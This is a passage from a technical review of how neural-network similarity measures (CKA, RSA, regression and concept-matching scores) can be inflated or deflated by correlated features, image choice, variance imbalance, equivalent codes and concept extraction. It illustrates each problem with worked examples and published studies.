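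When Kondapaneni and colleagues computed both scores for their four pairs of models, the regression score was usually higher. They attribute this to errors in concept extraction, which is plausible, but a regression that pools proxies would produce the same gap. The matching score may well be a lower bound on how well one model can predict the other. But it is not a lower bound on what the two models both encode, because the tail model and the wing model score 0.8 even though they encode nothing in common.

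### Why new photographs from the same source don't help

Researchers usually test a regression on images held out of its training, which shows whether it has overfitted to its training images. This test doesn't reveal whether the regression relies on the correlation between tail and wing, because birds photographed from the side show both in the held-out images too.

In the example, an analyst who predicts the tail from the wing neuron will be right for about 90 of any 100 new photographs from the same source, and the correlation will stay near 0.8. The prediction is wrong for all ten photographs that show one feature without the other, and the correlation among them is −1, but the other 90 outweigh them in an average over all 100. RSVC has the same problem because its held-out images come from the same dataset as its training images.

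Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, demonstrated this with images they generated, each containing two to four solid shapes out of six possible kinds. They trained networks to report which kinds were present. In one dataset, a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles) occurred together with a correlation of 0.89. The network had difficulty recognizing icospheres in a test set without the correlation, but its accuracy on a test set with the same correlation did not reveal this problem. When the two shapes always appeared together in training, accuracy on uncorrelated images was 99.5 per cent for the torus and 43.1 per cent for the icosphere.

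This experiment tests what a network learns, not how similar two trained networks are, but it makes the tail-and-wing scenario realistic. A network trained on correlated features may learn only one of them, and which one can depend on the training. Heidemann and colleagues first trained one network to report all six shapes, then trained a separate network for each shape. For a perfectly correlated cylinder and icosphere, using separate networks raised accuracy on the cylinder by 14 points and lowered it on the icosphere by 16. Two models trained differently could therefore learn different features from the same correlated pair. This is less likely when one feature is much easier to learn than the other, as the torus seems to be, because both models will then tend to learn the easier one.

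### How strongly do features correlate in real datasets?

Heidemann and colleagues also measured correlations between annotated attributes in two standard datasets. One of them, CUB, has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, for which they used 112 yes-or-no attributes such as "yellow belly". Of the 5,095 pairs of attributes they analysed, 119 correlate at 0.6 or more, and another 696 correlate between 0.2 and 0.6. The 119 pairs are about 2 per cent of the total, but they give each attribute an average of about two strongly correlated partners, though these are unevenly spread. The highest correlations are between attributes that describe the same colour on neighbouring parts, such as a blue forehead and a blue crown. The most negative are between attributes that exclude each other, such as small and medium size.

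By the derivation above, any of those 119 pairs could give a matching score of 0.6 or more to two models with nothing in common.

The other dataset, GTSRB, contains 50,000 images of German traffic signs in 43 classes. It has no attribute labels, so the researchers defined 43 attributes (colours, shapes, numbers and symbols) and assigned them to the classes. An octagonal shape and the word "stop" appear on only one sign, so they correlate almost perfectly. A white face and a red border often occur together, and do so on several signs.

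They split the test images for each pair of attributes into two sets to see whether networks had relied on such correlations. Dependent images show both attributes or neither, and independent images show exactly one. A network that recognizes each attribute without relying on the other should be equally accurate on both sets. On the bird data, the gap in accuracy was largest for pairs with correlations near 1 or −1. The traffic-sign data allowed this comparison for only 18 of 903 pairs, because most pairs had too few dependent or independent images.

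Heidemann and colleagues examined one of the 18 pairs by hand, the digits 1 and 2, which correlate at 0.64. Erasing the 1 from a sign hardly changed the network's output for either digit, while erasing the 2 changed both. Yet the comparison of accuracies had indicated that the 2 was the poorly learned digit. They suggest that features outside the pair may explain the contradiction. In some of their trained networks neither digit seemed to matter, so ruling out one suspected proxy does not rule out others.

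### What class selection and patches remove

RSVC's restriction to one class at a time and its use of patches both change the correlations among features.

Working within a class removes correlations that exist only between classes. Every stop sign is octagonal and carries the word "stop", so neither attribute varies or predicts anything among stop signs. All the GTSRB correlations are of this type, because the researchers assigned attributes by class. Much of the correlation between a blue forehead and a blue crown probably disappears too, since it mainly separates blue species from others. The remaining correlations come from differences between photographs of the same species, such as the bird's angle, the framing and the season, which also make the tail and wing appear or disappear together.

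Choosing photographs by the model's prediction can also create a correlation between independent features. Suppose tail and wing are independent, each visible in half of all bluejay photographs, and the model predicts "bluejay" whenever it detects at least one. This selection excludes the quarter of photographs with neither. Among the rest, a photograph without a tail must have a wing, and the correlation between the features is −0.5. The matching score would ignore this negative correlation, but a regression could use it.

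The effect of patches depends on where the features are. In the 100 photographs above, suppose each visible feature falls within one of a photograph's 16 patches. If tail and wing always fall in different patches, their correlation over all 1,600 patches drops from 0.8 to −0.03, and the proxy is useless. If they fall in the same patch whenever both are visible, the correlation rises to 0.90, because more than 1,500 patches now contain neither feature and count as agreement. Patches therefore protect against proxies in other parts of the picture but may worsen the problem when the proxy is next to the feature. The strongest correlations in the bird data are between neighbouring parts.

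The pink-square experiment of Kondapaneni and colleagues is an easy case. They placed the square at a random position in each photograph, so no natural feature shared a patch with it reliably enough to serve as a proxy. The model they had trained to ignore the square scored near zero on the other model's pink-square concept, as it should.

### Proxies in volleyball and barbell photographs

Proxies seem to affect predictions in real photographs. ResNet-50 has a concept in the volleyball class that responds to players in action, mostly with hands and arms near or above the net. A regression from ResNet-18's neurons predicted this concept poorly, giving values that were too high for balls high in the air and close-ups of nets, and too low for players at the net and close-ups of the ball.

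To find which neurons drove the prediction, the researchers then shuffled each neuron's activations among the patches, measured how much worse the prediction became, and inspected the six neurons that mattered most. Neuron 465 responds to the edge between a net and its background, to balls in the air, and apparently to other grid-like textures. Neuron 340 responds to athletes in indoor gyms, especially their lower bodies. Neuron 297 responds to close-ups of nets with hands or arms in the frame. The regression approximated the concept of a volleyball player by combining features that appear around one. Neuron 297 is a partial exception, because hands at a net are close to the target concept, so ResNet-18 may encode part of it.

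Similarly, in the barbell class, a ResNet-50 concept responds to hands lifting a barbell, often in front of a squat rack. Predictions of this concept from ViT-S were too high on patches full of weight plates and too low on hands, people and racks. Kondapaneni and colleagues conclude that ViT-S has no feature for hands lifting weights. Weight plates are an obvious proxy because photographs of people lifting barbells nearly always include them. In the rugby class, a ResNet-50 concept combines players' arms with the ball, and the regression from ResNet-18 seems to have used players' legs as a proxy.

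All three examples come from concepts with poor predictions, because the researchers were looking for differences between models. A proxy that worked better would leave fewer badly predicted patches to inspect, and a concept with a score of 0.9 would never reach this stage of the analysis. The examples show that the regressions use proxies when nothing better is available, but not how many high scores depend on proxies. Inspecting the most important neurons for a sample of high-scoring concepts would be an easy way to start finding out.

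### Keeping only the features that one network uses

An analyst who can't list the proxies in advance might try to break all the correlations at once. In *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) proposed doing this with a technique called representation inversion. Earlier work had traced part of the overestimate in similarity scores to resemblances between whole images. Jones, Springer and colleagues used inversion to remove a further part, which they attributed to features that occur together within an image.

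The technique starts from two images of different classes, a seed and a target. Gradient descent changes the pixels of the seed, step by step, until the network's activations for it nearly match those for the target:

$$
\min_{s}\ \lVert f(s)-f(t)\rVert_2
$$

Here f gives the activations of the layer before the output, s is the seed image being changed, and t is the fixed target. Many images would satisfy this condition, including the target itself. But gradient descent makes local changes, so it tends to add only what the network responds to and leave the rest of the seed alone. Jones (2022), in *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity*, gives the example of a network that recognizes cats by their tails alone. If the seed is a toucan and the target is a cat, the result is a toucan with a cat's tail. The image has no cat ears, so a second network that recognizes cats by their ears would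 not detect a cat in it.

Inversion through the tail model copies the tail from the target but leaves the wing present or absent, as it was in the seed. The analyst paired seeds and targets at random, so the two features are no longer correlated in the resulting images. The score between the tail model and the wing model therefore falls from 0.8 to about zero, while a second tail model would keep its high score with the first.

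Jones and colleagues applied this to nine architectures trained on ImageNet. On ordinary validation images, linear CKA between pairs of architectures averaged 0.67. It was much lower on inverted images, but rose again for adversarially robust networks, which are trained on images altered slightly to mislead them as much as possible. The more robust the networks were, the more similar they were, whatever their architecture. Jones and colleagues inferred that robust networks tend towards a universal set of representations.

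Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) arrived at inversion independently in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*. They trained two ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, changing only the random starting weights. Linear CKA between the two networks was 0.967. They then built inverted images that one network represented almost exactly like the originals, and used CKA to compare the other network's activations for the inverted images with its activations for the originals. The similarity was 0.605 with images built for one network and 0.562 with images built for the other. For two robust networks, the corresponding similarities were 0.934 and 0.939.

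They argue that no measure computed only from two tables of activations could have revealed this, because testing whether a network ignores a change to an image requires making the change and running the network again. The argument is right in principle, and it applies to concept scores as much as to CKA.

It is less clear that correlated visual features explain the drop. Two networks with the same architecture, training images and procedure would probably learn much the same tails and wings, yet their similarity score fell from 0.967 to about 0.6. Some inverted images in Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich's *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) suggest another reason. For standard networks, the inverted image looks almost exactly like the seed. Gradient descent has found pixel changes, hardly visible to a person, that produce the target's activations in the network.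 A second network that doesn't respond to those particular changes will score badly even if it relies on the same visible features. For robust networks, the inverted images contain recognizable parts of the target. One made from a picture of a fish has the fins and skin texture but not the dark background. Here the method seems to work as intended. For standard networks, a low score can come from reliance on different visible features, sensitivity to different pixel changes that people can hardly see, or both.

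The score also depends on how the inverted images are chosen. When Nanda and colleagues searched for images that matched in one network and differed as much as possible in the other, the score fell below 0.1, even for the two robust networks.

The 2025 paper mainly re-examines the claim about universal representations. Its researchers compared networks on ImageNet, a 100-class subset of it, and CIFAR-10, at up to five levels of robustness, using CKA and three other similarity measures. They ran each pair on ordinary images and on images inverted through each network in turn. On ImageNet, they confirmed that similarity rises with robustness. On the other two datasets, the trend on ordinary images disappeared for every measure except one that compares nearest neighbours. On inverted images, the trend held for all three datasets.

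On ordinary images, robust networks agreed about the class less often than standard networks did, although their representations on ImageNet were more alike. By three of the four measures, the representations of two robust networks were more similar on images where their predictions disagreed than on images where they agreed. The researchers traced the disagreement to the final classification layer. When they replaced it with a newly trained one, agreement rose above that of the original networks, both robust and standard. Inversion remains a useful idea for concept scores when the networks are robust, but a high score on inverted images doesn't establish that two models make similar predictions.

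### Matching distances instead of matching features

RSA compares distances between images, so two networks that encode different features can get a high score if images that are close in one feature are also close in the other. The features don't have to occur together in any simple way. Suppose a network puts dogs and cats at a distance of 1, dogs and planes at 4, and cats and planes at 5. Suppose also that every picture contains one added coloured pixel, in column 4 for dogs, column 5 for cats and column 0 for planes. The distances between the pixels are also 1, 4 and 5, so a network that encodes only the pixel's column gets a perfect RSA score against the first network.

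In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) trained one copy of VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and other copies on images with a single added pixel whose position gave away the class. These other copies classified perfectly with the pixel and were near chance without it, so they clearly relied on it. In one version, the researchers arranged the pixel positions so that the distances between them mirrored the distances between classes in the ordinary network. On images with the pixel, that version's RSA score against the ordinary network was about as high as the score between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower when the arrangement was unrelated or reversed. The researchers call this the mimic effect.

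They repeated the exercise with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, an area involved in recognizing objects. A network that relied entirely on a small patch added to each image matched the animals' responses just as well as a network trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on the same images.

Real images aren't arranged to match brain data, so in a further study the researchers placed the pixels according to the ordinary hierarchy of categories instead. They put pixels for animate things near one another and away from those for inanimate things, and within the animate group they kept faces apart from bodies. This arrangement matched responses from human cortex as closely as a network trained on natural images did, while random positions scored significantly lower. Many real features probably follow the same hierarchy, since dogs and cats resemble each other in shape,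 colour and texture more than either resembles a plane. Dujmović and colleagues conclude that such confounds are plausible in popular datasets, but acknowledge that their simulations can't establish whether any particular published result depends on one. They also doubt that cross-validation helps, because an unknown confound may run through the whole dataset.

### Which features drive Brain-Score?

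RSVC's regression score most closely resembles Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by how well a linear regression from their activations predicts recordings from the visual cortex. Its developers intend the ranking to measure how well networks model object recognition. Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, tested that interpretation with one of Brain-Score's datasets, which contains macaques' responses to 3,200 images. Each image shows one of 64 objects, with the pose varied and the background chosen at random.

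Some of the images show the same object in the same pose on different backgrounds, which let Malhotra and Bowers test whether the regression's predictions depended on the object. They trained the regression with Brain-Score's code and kept 168 pairs of images for testing. In the control condition, the network processed the image the monkey had seen, and in the swap condition, it processed the same object in the same pose on another background. The swap cut the explained variance by more than half for the four networks they tested, although it should have made little difference if the predictions depended on the object.

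The background was random, so it can't have served as a proxy for the object. More likely, the recorded neurons respond partly to backgrounds, and the networks encode something about backgrounds that predicts those responses. That may be a real similarity between network and brain, but it isn't similarity in object recognition, which is how users of the benchmark interpret the score. The drop might also overstate the background's role if a new background disturbs how the network encodes the object. Malhotra and Bowers add that the swap leaves other confounds in place. For instance, shape and texture are still confounded in the remaining prediction, and many networks rely on texture where people rely on shape.

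Naming a concept "tail" carries a similar risk. If the concept's coefficients vary partly with the sky behind the tail, another model can get a high similarity score by encoding the sky. A similar experiment would detect this, and it requires only a way to change the background while keeping the bird.

### When shared prediction is enough

None of this is an error for users like the engineer with the old filing system, who needs only good predictions, whether they come from the tail or from five things around it. Theory partly supports this view. *Stitching* joins the early layers of one model to the later layers of another, usually with a small trained layer in between. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proves that a measure of alignment between two representations bounds the error of the stitched model. A high whole-representation score therefore gives some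 assurance that one model can replace part of another.

Pooling proxies also limits the damage when one of them fails. If one of the five proxies no longer correlates with anything in new photographs, the regression score with the old weights falls from 0.83 to 0.74, which would be acceptable in many applications. A prediction that depended on that proxy alone would fall from 0.50 to zero. Pooling loses this advantage if all five proxies share a cause. For example, if the wing, crest and collar are visible only because the bird is side-on, none of them will be visible in photographs taken from the front.

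The engineer can't use successful prediction to conclude what the models encode. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, stitched together models with very different biases. They also stitched models trained for entirely different tasks, and even clustered random noise, into networks trained to recognize images. A follow-up, *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025), changed the method to also account for which differences between inputs each model ignores. Models trained to rely on different cues in CIFAR-10 images had appeared compatible under ordinary stitching, but under the new method the stitched model's performance quickly fell to chance.

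Dujmović and colleagues discuss a more philosophical version of the reply. On a holistic view of representation, an internal state gets its meaning from its relations to other internal states and not from anything in the world. Two systems with the same distances between their states then represent alike by definition, so a tail model that mimics a wing model is no counterexample. Someone who holds this view can accept every score in this section as correct. In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) study the opposite case, in which functionally equivalent codes get different similarity matrices. They also allow that the dependence may be "either a bug or a feature".

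But the holist still has to say which images the score refers to. The single-pixel network's similarity to an ordinary network was almost perfect on images with the pixel and low on the same images without it. The holistic view also doesn't help the biologist who wants to know whether a model has a component for tails. She needs photographs in which tails and the features that usually accompany them appear separately or, if someone has annotated those features, a partial correlation that holds them constant.

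## How the choice of images changes whole-representation scores

Using photographs that show tails and wings separately would prevent one feature from substituting for the other, but a CKA or RSA score would still depend on which images are used. Both measures compare models using the similarities between pairs of images in each model's representation, and some images are already similar as inputs.

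### Resemblance inherited from the pixels

Two photographs of a small bird against a bright sky have similar pixel values. A network's first layer applies simple filters to those pixels, so it will usually give the two photographs similar activations, whatever the filters are. The similarities between images in any two networks therefore match to some extent simply because both networks received the same images. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) treats this match as a confound and proposes a correction.

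They demonstrated the problem with 20 CIFAR-10 images and the first layer of ResNet-18. They made one pair of random networks by adding large random noise to every parameter of a trained network, separately for each member. The other pair was a network trained on ImageNet and the same network after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. CKA was 0.99 for the random pair and 0.95 for the trained pair, even though the trained pair would be expected to share many low-level features and the random pair few.

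The correction works on tables of similarities. For each network, K is the table of dot products between the activation vectors of every pair of images, after subtracting each neuron's mean. CKA is the cosine between K₁ and K₂, with each table treated as one long list of numbers. A third table, K₀, contains the dot products between the images' pixel values. Cui and colleagues first find the multiple of K₀ that best fits each network's table, then subtract it:

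$$
\hat\alpha_i=\frac{\langle K_0,K_i\rangle}{\langle K_0,K_0\rangle},\qquad dK_i=K_i-\hat\alpha_i K_0
$$

Here ⟨ , ⟩ means multiplying two tables entry by entry and summing. Suppose each network's table is the sum of a part inherited from the pixels and a network-specific part, and the two network-specific parts are unrelated to each other and to the pixels. If the inherited part has nine times the squared norm of the network-specific part, CKA is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. Subtracting the inherited part from both tables reduces the score to zero.

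A table of dot products never has negative eigenvalues, but the difference between two such tables can, and CKA is not designed for that case. Cui and colleagues therefore set the negative eigenvalues to zero before computing CKA. For RSA, they subtract pixel distances from activation distances in the same way, but skip the eigenvalue step because rank correlation doesn't need it.

With the correction, the random pair's score fell from 0.99 to 0.43 and the trained pair's from 0.95 to 0.72, so the trained pair now scored higher. CKA can't be negative for tables without negative eigenvalues, so chance agreement always adds to the score, and with only 20 images it can add a lot. The random pair's 0.43 therefore doesn't mean that the two networks share nearly half their features.

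In a preprint of the same paper, Cui and colleagues tested the correction in each of ResNet-18's eight blocks of layers. They compared one network trained on ImageNet with 50 trained on CIFAR-10, and counted how many of the 50 pairs scored above the 95 per cent interval for pairs of random networks.

| Block | CKA | Corrected CKA | RSA | Corrected RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 18% | 100% |
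| 2 | 94% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 to 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The random networks here had large noise added to their weights. When the researchers shuffled the trained weights instead, uncorrected CKA did better, detecting every pair in block 3 and 28 per cent of pairs in block 4.

In the last three blocks, the trained pairs scored well below the random ones, with or without the correction. Cui and colleagues suggest that the later layers really differ because ImageNet and CIFAR-10 contain different classes. They also acknowledge that after many nonlinear layers, it may no longer be possible to separate out the pixels' influence and subtract it. They tried subtracting the previous layer's table instead of the pixels' table. This raised detection in block 5 from 4 to 78 per cent with shuffled weights as the baseline, but lowered detection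 in block 4 from 100 to 42 per cent with noisy weights. It also discards everything the earlier layers contributed.

### What subtracting pixel similarity leaves behind

The correction does little about features that occur together. A bluejay's visible tail affects only a small part of the picture, while dot products between pixels depend on brightness and colour across the whole frame. In the earlier example of a tail model and a wing model, K₀ would hardly reflect either feature, so CKA would stay near 0.64.

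Subtracting K₀ can also remove a feature that two networks share, as when both detect blue sky and the sky dominates the pixel similarities. Cui and colleagues note that in some neuroscience applications the structure of the inputs is worth keeping.

The correction is most useful for comparing scores from different sets of images. In one experiment, Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual text model separately on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian, then compared each fine-tuned model with the original on test sentences in the same language. They expected lower similarity for languages further from English, the largest part of the original training data, but the rank correlation between CKA scores and the languages' similarity to English was −0.23. The correction raised it to 0.72. In a parallel experiment with photographs, clip art, sketches and doodles, the correlation rose only from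 0.68 to 0.75. Each experiment had just four domains, so the exact correlations don't mean much, but the change of sign for text still suggests that the correction matters.

Cui and colleagues expect corrected and uncorrected CKA to lead to similar conclusions when networks are compared on a single dataset, such as networks that differ only in their starting weights. When CKA was used to predict which networks would have similar accuracy on corrupted images, the correction raised the average rank correlation only from 0.139 to 0.145.

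### One strong feature can hide the rest

CKA can also be too high when the pixels have nothing to do with it. Let a, b and c be independent features, each with variance 1. One network has two neurons with activations 3a and b, and another has two with activations 3a and c. Across the networks, only the two neurons for a are correlated, so

$$
\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{9^2}{\sqrt{9^2+1^2}\,\sqrt{9^2+1^2}}=\frac{81}{82}\approx 0.99
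$$

although b and c have nothing in common. If the factor is s instead of 3, the score is s⁴/(s⁴ + 1), which gives 0.94 for a factor of 2 and 0.50 for a factor of 1.

Adding weak unshared features changes the score slowly. If both networks encode 3a, and each also encodes nine unit-variance features that the other lacks, CKA is 81/(81 + 9), or 0.90, even though they share only one feature in ten. If the networks instead share the nine weak features but each has a different strong one, CKA is 9/(9 + 81), or 0.10, even though they share nine features in ten.

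How much a feature varies depends on the images as well as the network. Suppose a is the brightness of the background. With the same networks, the first score falls from 0.99 to 0.50 on a set of photographs where brightness varies a third as much, and to zero on photographs with identical backgrounds.

If pixel similarity depended only on brightness, subtracting it would help by removing a from both tables. The comparison would then be between b and c, and the score would be zero. If a is something that pixel comparisons miss, such as whether the bird faces the camera, the score stays at 0.99. Rescaling every neuron to variance 1 would lower the score to 0.50, but only because each feature in this example has its own neuron. If every neuron responded to a mixture of the two features, a could still dominate after rescaling.

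Trained networks give some features far more variance than others, as with the easy and hard features of binary digits described earlier. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report several independent features, each through its own output, so that all the features mattered equally to the task. The easy features still tended to take up more variance, and training on the hard feature first reduced this difference but did not eliminate it. A feature present in a tenth of the training inputs also took up less variance than an equally difficult one present in half of them.

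For vision, they generated images of single objects and trained networks to report colour, texture and shape. In plain convolutional networks, colour dominated the last pooling layer. In ResNets, which add shortcut connections between layers, shape dominated, although colour was the easiest feature for both architectures to learn. An RSA comparison of the two architectures could therefore give a low score even though both networks report the same three properties. When the researchers switched to images of three objects and yes-or-no questions, colour and texture dominated shape in both architectures. Which features dominate therefore depends on the images and the task as well as the architecture, and isn't easy to predict.

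Lampinen and colleagues then used RSA to compare small networks that had each learned two features. The hard features indicated whether the sum of several inputs was odd or even. Two networks that both computed hard features had a lower similarity score with each other than either had with a network that computed only easy features. Switching from Euclidean to cosine distance gave qualitatively similar results.

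A feature's low variance is not evidence that the network doesn't use it. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether low-variance features matter by shifting a network's activations along the direction for one of two features. They could reverse the network's answer about that feature for every test input without changing its answers about the other. The hard feature needed a smaller shift than the easy one because it varied less.

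The paper warns in its discussion that these imbalances can make a comparison either overestimate or underestimate how much two systems have in common. The warning also applies to concept extraction. A concept for b would correctly score zero against the network with 3a and c, but it has to be extracted first. A sparse autoencoder trained to minimize squared error may miss it, because reconstructing 3a reduces the error more than reconstructing b.

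### Equivalent codes with different scores

The simplest functionally equivalent codes that Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth study come from a layer that encodes a direction, such as the way a bird faces when seen from above. Four neurons divide up the circle. Each responds most strongly to one preferred direction and not at all to directions 90 degrees or more away from it:

$$
h_i(x)=\max\bigl(0,\cos(x-\theta_i)\bigr),\qquad \theta_i=\varphi+90^\circ(i-1)
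$$

The preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, but the angle φ of the first is arbitrary. For birds facing 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and φ between 0 and 90 degrees, the dot product between the activations for birds j and k is

$$
K_{jk}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if they face the same way}\\ \rho=\sin\varphi\cos\varphi & \text{if they face } 90^\circ \text{ apart}\\ 0 & \text{if they face opposite ways}\end{cases}
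$$

At φ = 0, each bird activates one neuron, no two birds share a neuron, and ρ is 0. At φ = 45°, each bird activates two neurons at 0.71. Birds facing neighbouring directions share one of these neurons, so ρ is 0.71², or 0.5.

A later layer can recover the bird's direction equally well in both cases by multiplying each activation by a unit vector in that neuron's preferred direction and adding the results. For a bird facing 0° and φ = 45°, the sum is 0.71 × (0.71, 0.71) + 0.71 × (0.71, −0.71) = (1, 0), which is the bird's direction. This works for every φ, as long as the vectors turn with the neurons' preferred directions. Yet CKA between the codes at φ = 0° and φ = 45° is √(2/3), or about 0.82.

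That figure is specific to the four test directions. With birds facing every direction around the circle, CKA between the same two codes is 0.94. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth point out that if two directions activate the same neurons, their similarity doesn't depend on φ. A test set can therefore hide or exaggerate the difference between two codes.

The correction of Cui and colleagues isn't reliable here either. Rotating all the inputs by the same angle leaves the similarities between them unchanged, so, as Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove, the correction subtracts the same table from both codes' tables and the difference between them remains. The correction can also make the score worse. In this example, each code's table is half the input similarities plus a part that depends on φ. Subtracting the input similarities removes most of what the codes have in common, and over the whole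 circle the score falls from 0.94 to almost zero.

The two codes are equivalent only for tasks that treat all directions alike. If the upright orientation is special, as it is for most photographs, φ may matter to the task, and a similarity measure should then be sensitive to it.

More neurons reduce the problem. For this type of code, when the number of neurons n is a multiple of four, the similarity between neighbouring test directions, relative to a direction's similarity to itself, varies with φ over a range of (2/n)tan(π/n). This range is 0.50 for four neurons, 0.10 for eight and 0.02 for sixteen. These values assume that each neuron responds to half the circle, and the range grows if neurons respond more narrowly. Training can also reduce the effective number of neurons. In one simulation, 15 neurons gradually lined up along four directions, and in another, a penalty on activity silenced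 all but four neurons.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth found the same effect with images. They trained 1,000 small networks to reproduce 180 rotated copies of one handwritten Japanese character, then estimated each network's angle φ from its neurons' responses. Among the networks with 15 active neurons, φ had no clear relation to reconstruction error (correlation 0.03), but CKA between two networks fell as the difference between their angles grew (correlation −0.91). The similarity tables of three standard pretrained vision models also changed with the images' rotation, though the researchers don't claim that those models' codes are functionally equivalent at different rotations.

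### When RSA and CKA do track function

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how far a similarity table can change while a network's outputs stay the same. They analysed networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity, where the output for an input x is B₂B₁x. Replacing B₁ with QB₁ and B₂ with B₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, leaves the output unchanged but can greatly change the hidden activations.

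For example, suppose a network has two hidden neurons, a and b. One version of it triples the first neuron's activation and divides that neuron's outgoing weights by 3, giving 3a and b. Another does the same to the second neuron, giving a and 3b. Both versions encode the same two features and compute the same outputs, but the CKA between them is 18/82, or 0.22. The earlier pair shared only one of two features and had a CKA of 0.99.

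Braun and colleagues show that the hidden layer can have almost any similarity table without affecting the outputs on the training data. For example, they arranged one network's hidden activations in the shape of an elephant. The exceptions are two families of solutions, one that minimizes the total squared size of the weights and one that minimizes the squared hidden activations plus the squared outgoing weights. Within either family, the training data fully determine the similarity table, so RSA reflects what the network computes. When a network from one family is compared with a network from the other, RSA gives an imperfect score even if both compute the same function.

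In their simulations, how well linear regression could predict one network's hidden layer from another's depended mainly on the type of solution, and less on whether the two networks computed the same function. Networks that kept information irrelevant to their own task were the best predictors, even of networks with a different task. The same effect could inflate a regression score such as RSVC's.

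Braun and colleagues looked for pressures that would favour the special families, which could explain why trained networks sometimes resemble each other even though many solutions work equally well. They found that robustness to noise in the weights favours these families, but robustness to noise in the inputs and good performance on new data do not. If a feature has scale s in the hidden layer and outgoing weight 1/s, the damage from weight noise grows with s² + 1/s² when the noise in the two layers is suitably scaled. This sum is 2 for s = 1 and 9.1 for s = 3, so extreme rescalings are fragile.

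They also rearranged the hidden activations of a nonlinear digit classifier into a picture of two elephants without changing its predicted class for any training image. They had to construct this solution deliberately, whereas ordinary training from small starting weights produced a similarity table that reflected the digit classes. These results show that such differences are possible, but don't establish how often they occur between trained vision models.

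Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, argue that hard tasks leave much less freedom to networks with no spare neurons. They prove that two networks' neurons in a given layer must match one to one, apart from scale, if a linear map (plus a constant) turns one network's activations into the other's in both that layer and the next, and the next layer uses the nonlinear effect of every neuron in the earlier one. For the common nonlinearity that replaces negative values with zero, the proof relies on the bend in a neuron's response where it switches on. A linear map can't remove that bend, so neurons that switch on at different points can't produce matching activations in the next layer. The paper also proves that, in networks with no redundant neurons, agreement at the last layer alone extends backwards layer by layer, except for a vanishingly small set of possible weights.

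Even this doesn't guarantee a high RSA or CKA score, because a network can contain copies of the same neuron. Nine copies contribute as much to the similarity table as one neuron three times as strong. If one network has nine neurons for a and one for b, and another has one for a and nine for b, CKA is again 0.22, although each network's responses perfectly predict the other's. Yamins and Nayebi therefore divide the similarity table into a core, which reflects the task, and a remainder produced by copies and similar redundancies. Under their conditions, linearly equivalent networks have the same core, but the remainder can dominate the uncorrected score. They propose ways to remove the redundancies before comparing networks.

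They also prove that a nearly perfect CKA guarantees that the two representations fit well after a rotation and a change of overall scale. But representations can fit well overall and still differ in a weak feature. In the pair where one network has 3a and b and the other has 3a and c, the unshared features account for only a tenth of each network's variance, and a score of 0.99 is not close enough to 1 to rule out such a difference.

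It is unclear how well the theory describes real vision models, which usually have many more neurons than their task requires. Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether networks are minimal enough and whether training avoids the exceptional weights. The neuron-by-neuron result also does not apply to a transformer's residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to. That stream carries the class token that RSVC uses for ViTs.

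Bo and colleagues reported in 2024 that RSA and CKA were more closely related to models' behaviour than linear regression was. This seems to contradict Yamins and Nayebi, but they reply that the theory doesn't cover many of the networks in that comparison, because those networks had random filters and performed poorly. They predict the opposite ranking among networks that perform a hard task well, but have not tested this.

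An analyst who gets a low CKA score can run regressions between the two representations in both directions. In the example with nine copies, both regressions are perfect, so the low score comes from redundancy. Regressions can also reveal a difference when the score is high. When one representation contains 3a and b and the other contains 3a and c, CKA is 0.99, but the regression for b fails.

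## When concept extraction merges or splits features

Unlike CKA and RSA, a concept score requires extracting concepts first, and this step can distort the score. Kondapaneni and colleagues give an example in which two models both encode a dog's ears and its snout. The extraction method finds one concept for ears and snout together in the first model, but a separate concept for each in the second. Neither separate concept matches the merged one perfectly, so the matching score is below 1 even though both models encode the same two features.

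### How much merging and splitting change the score

Let a and b be the strengths of the ears and the snout in each patch, both with variance 1, and let r be the correlation between them. The merged concept has the coefficients a + b, and its correlation with the ears is

$$
\operatorname{corr}(a+b,\,a)=\frac{1+r}{\sqrt{2+2r}}=\sqrt{\frac{1+r}{2}}
$$

A unit that mixes ears and snout equally has the same correlation with each. The matching score is therefore 0.71 if ears and snout vary independently, and 0.95 if they are correlated at r = 0.8. Merging more features lowers the score further. Longon and colleagues show that a unit mixing n independent features equally has a correlation of 1/√n with each of them, which is 0.58 for three features.

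The two models' dictionaries (sets of concept directions) may merge features in different combinations. If one dictionary joins the ears (a) to the snout (b) and the other joins the ears to the collar (c), the concepts are a + b and a + c. If all three features are independent, the score is 0.5. Longon and colleagues describe a case where this happens to every concept. One system groups its features as (1, 2), (3, 4) and so on, and the other as (2, 3), (4, 5) and so on. The two systems encode the same features, but each concept shares only one feature with its best match.

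Features rarely vary by equal amounts. If the standard deviation of the ears is three times that of the snout and the two are independent, the merged concept correlates at 3/√10, or 0.95, with the ears and at 1/√10, or 0.32, with the snout. An analyst would probably conclude that the first model hardly encodes the snout.

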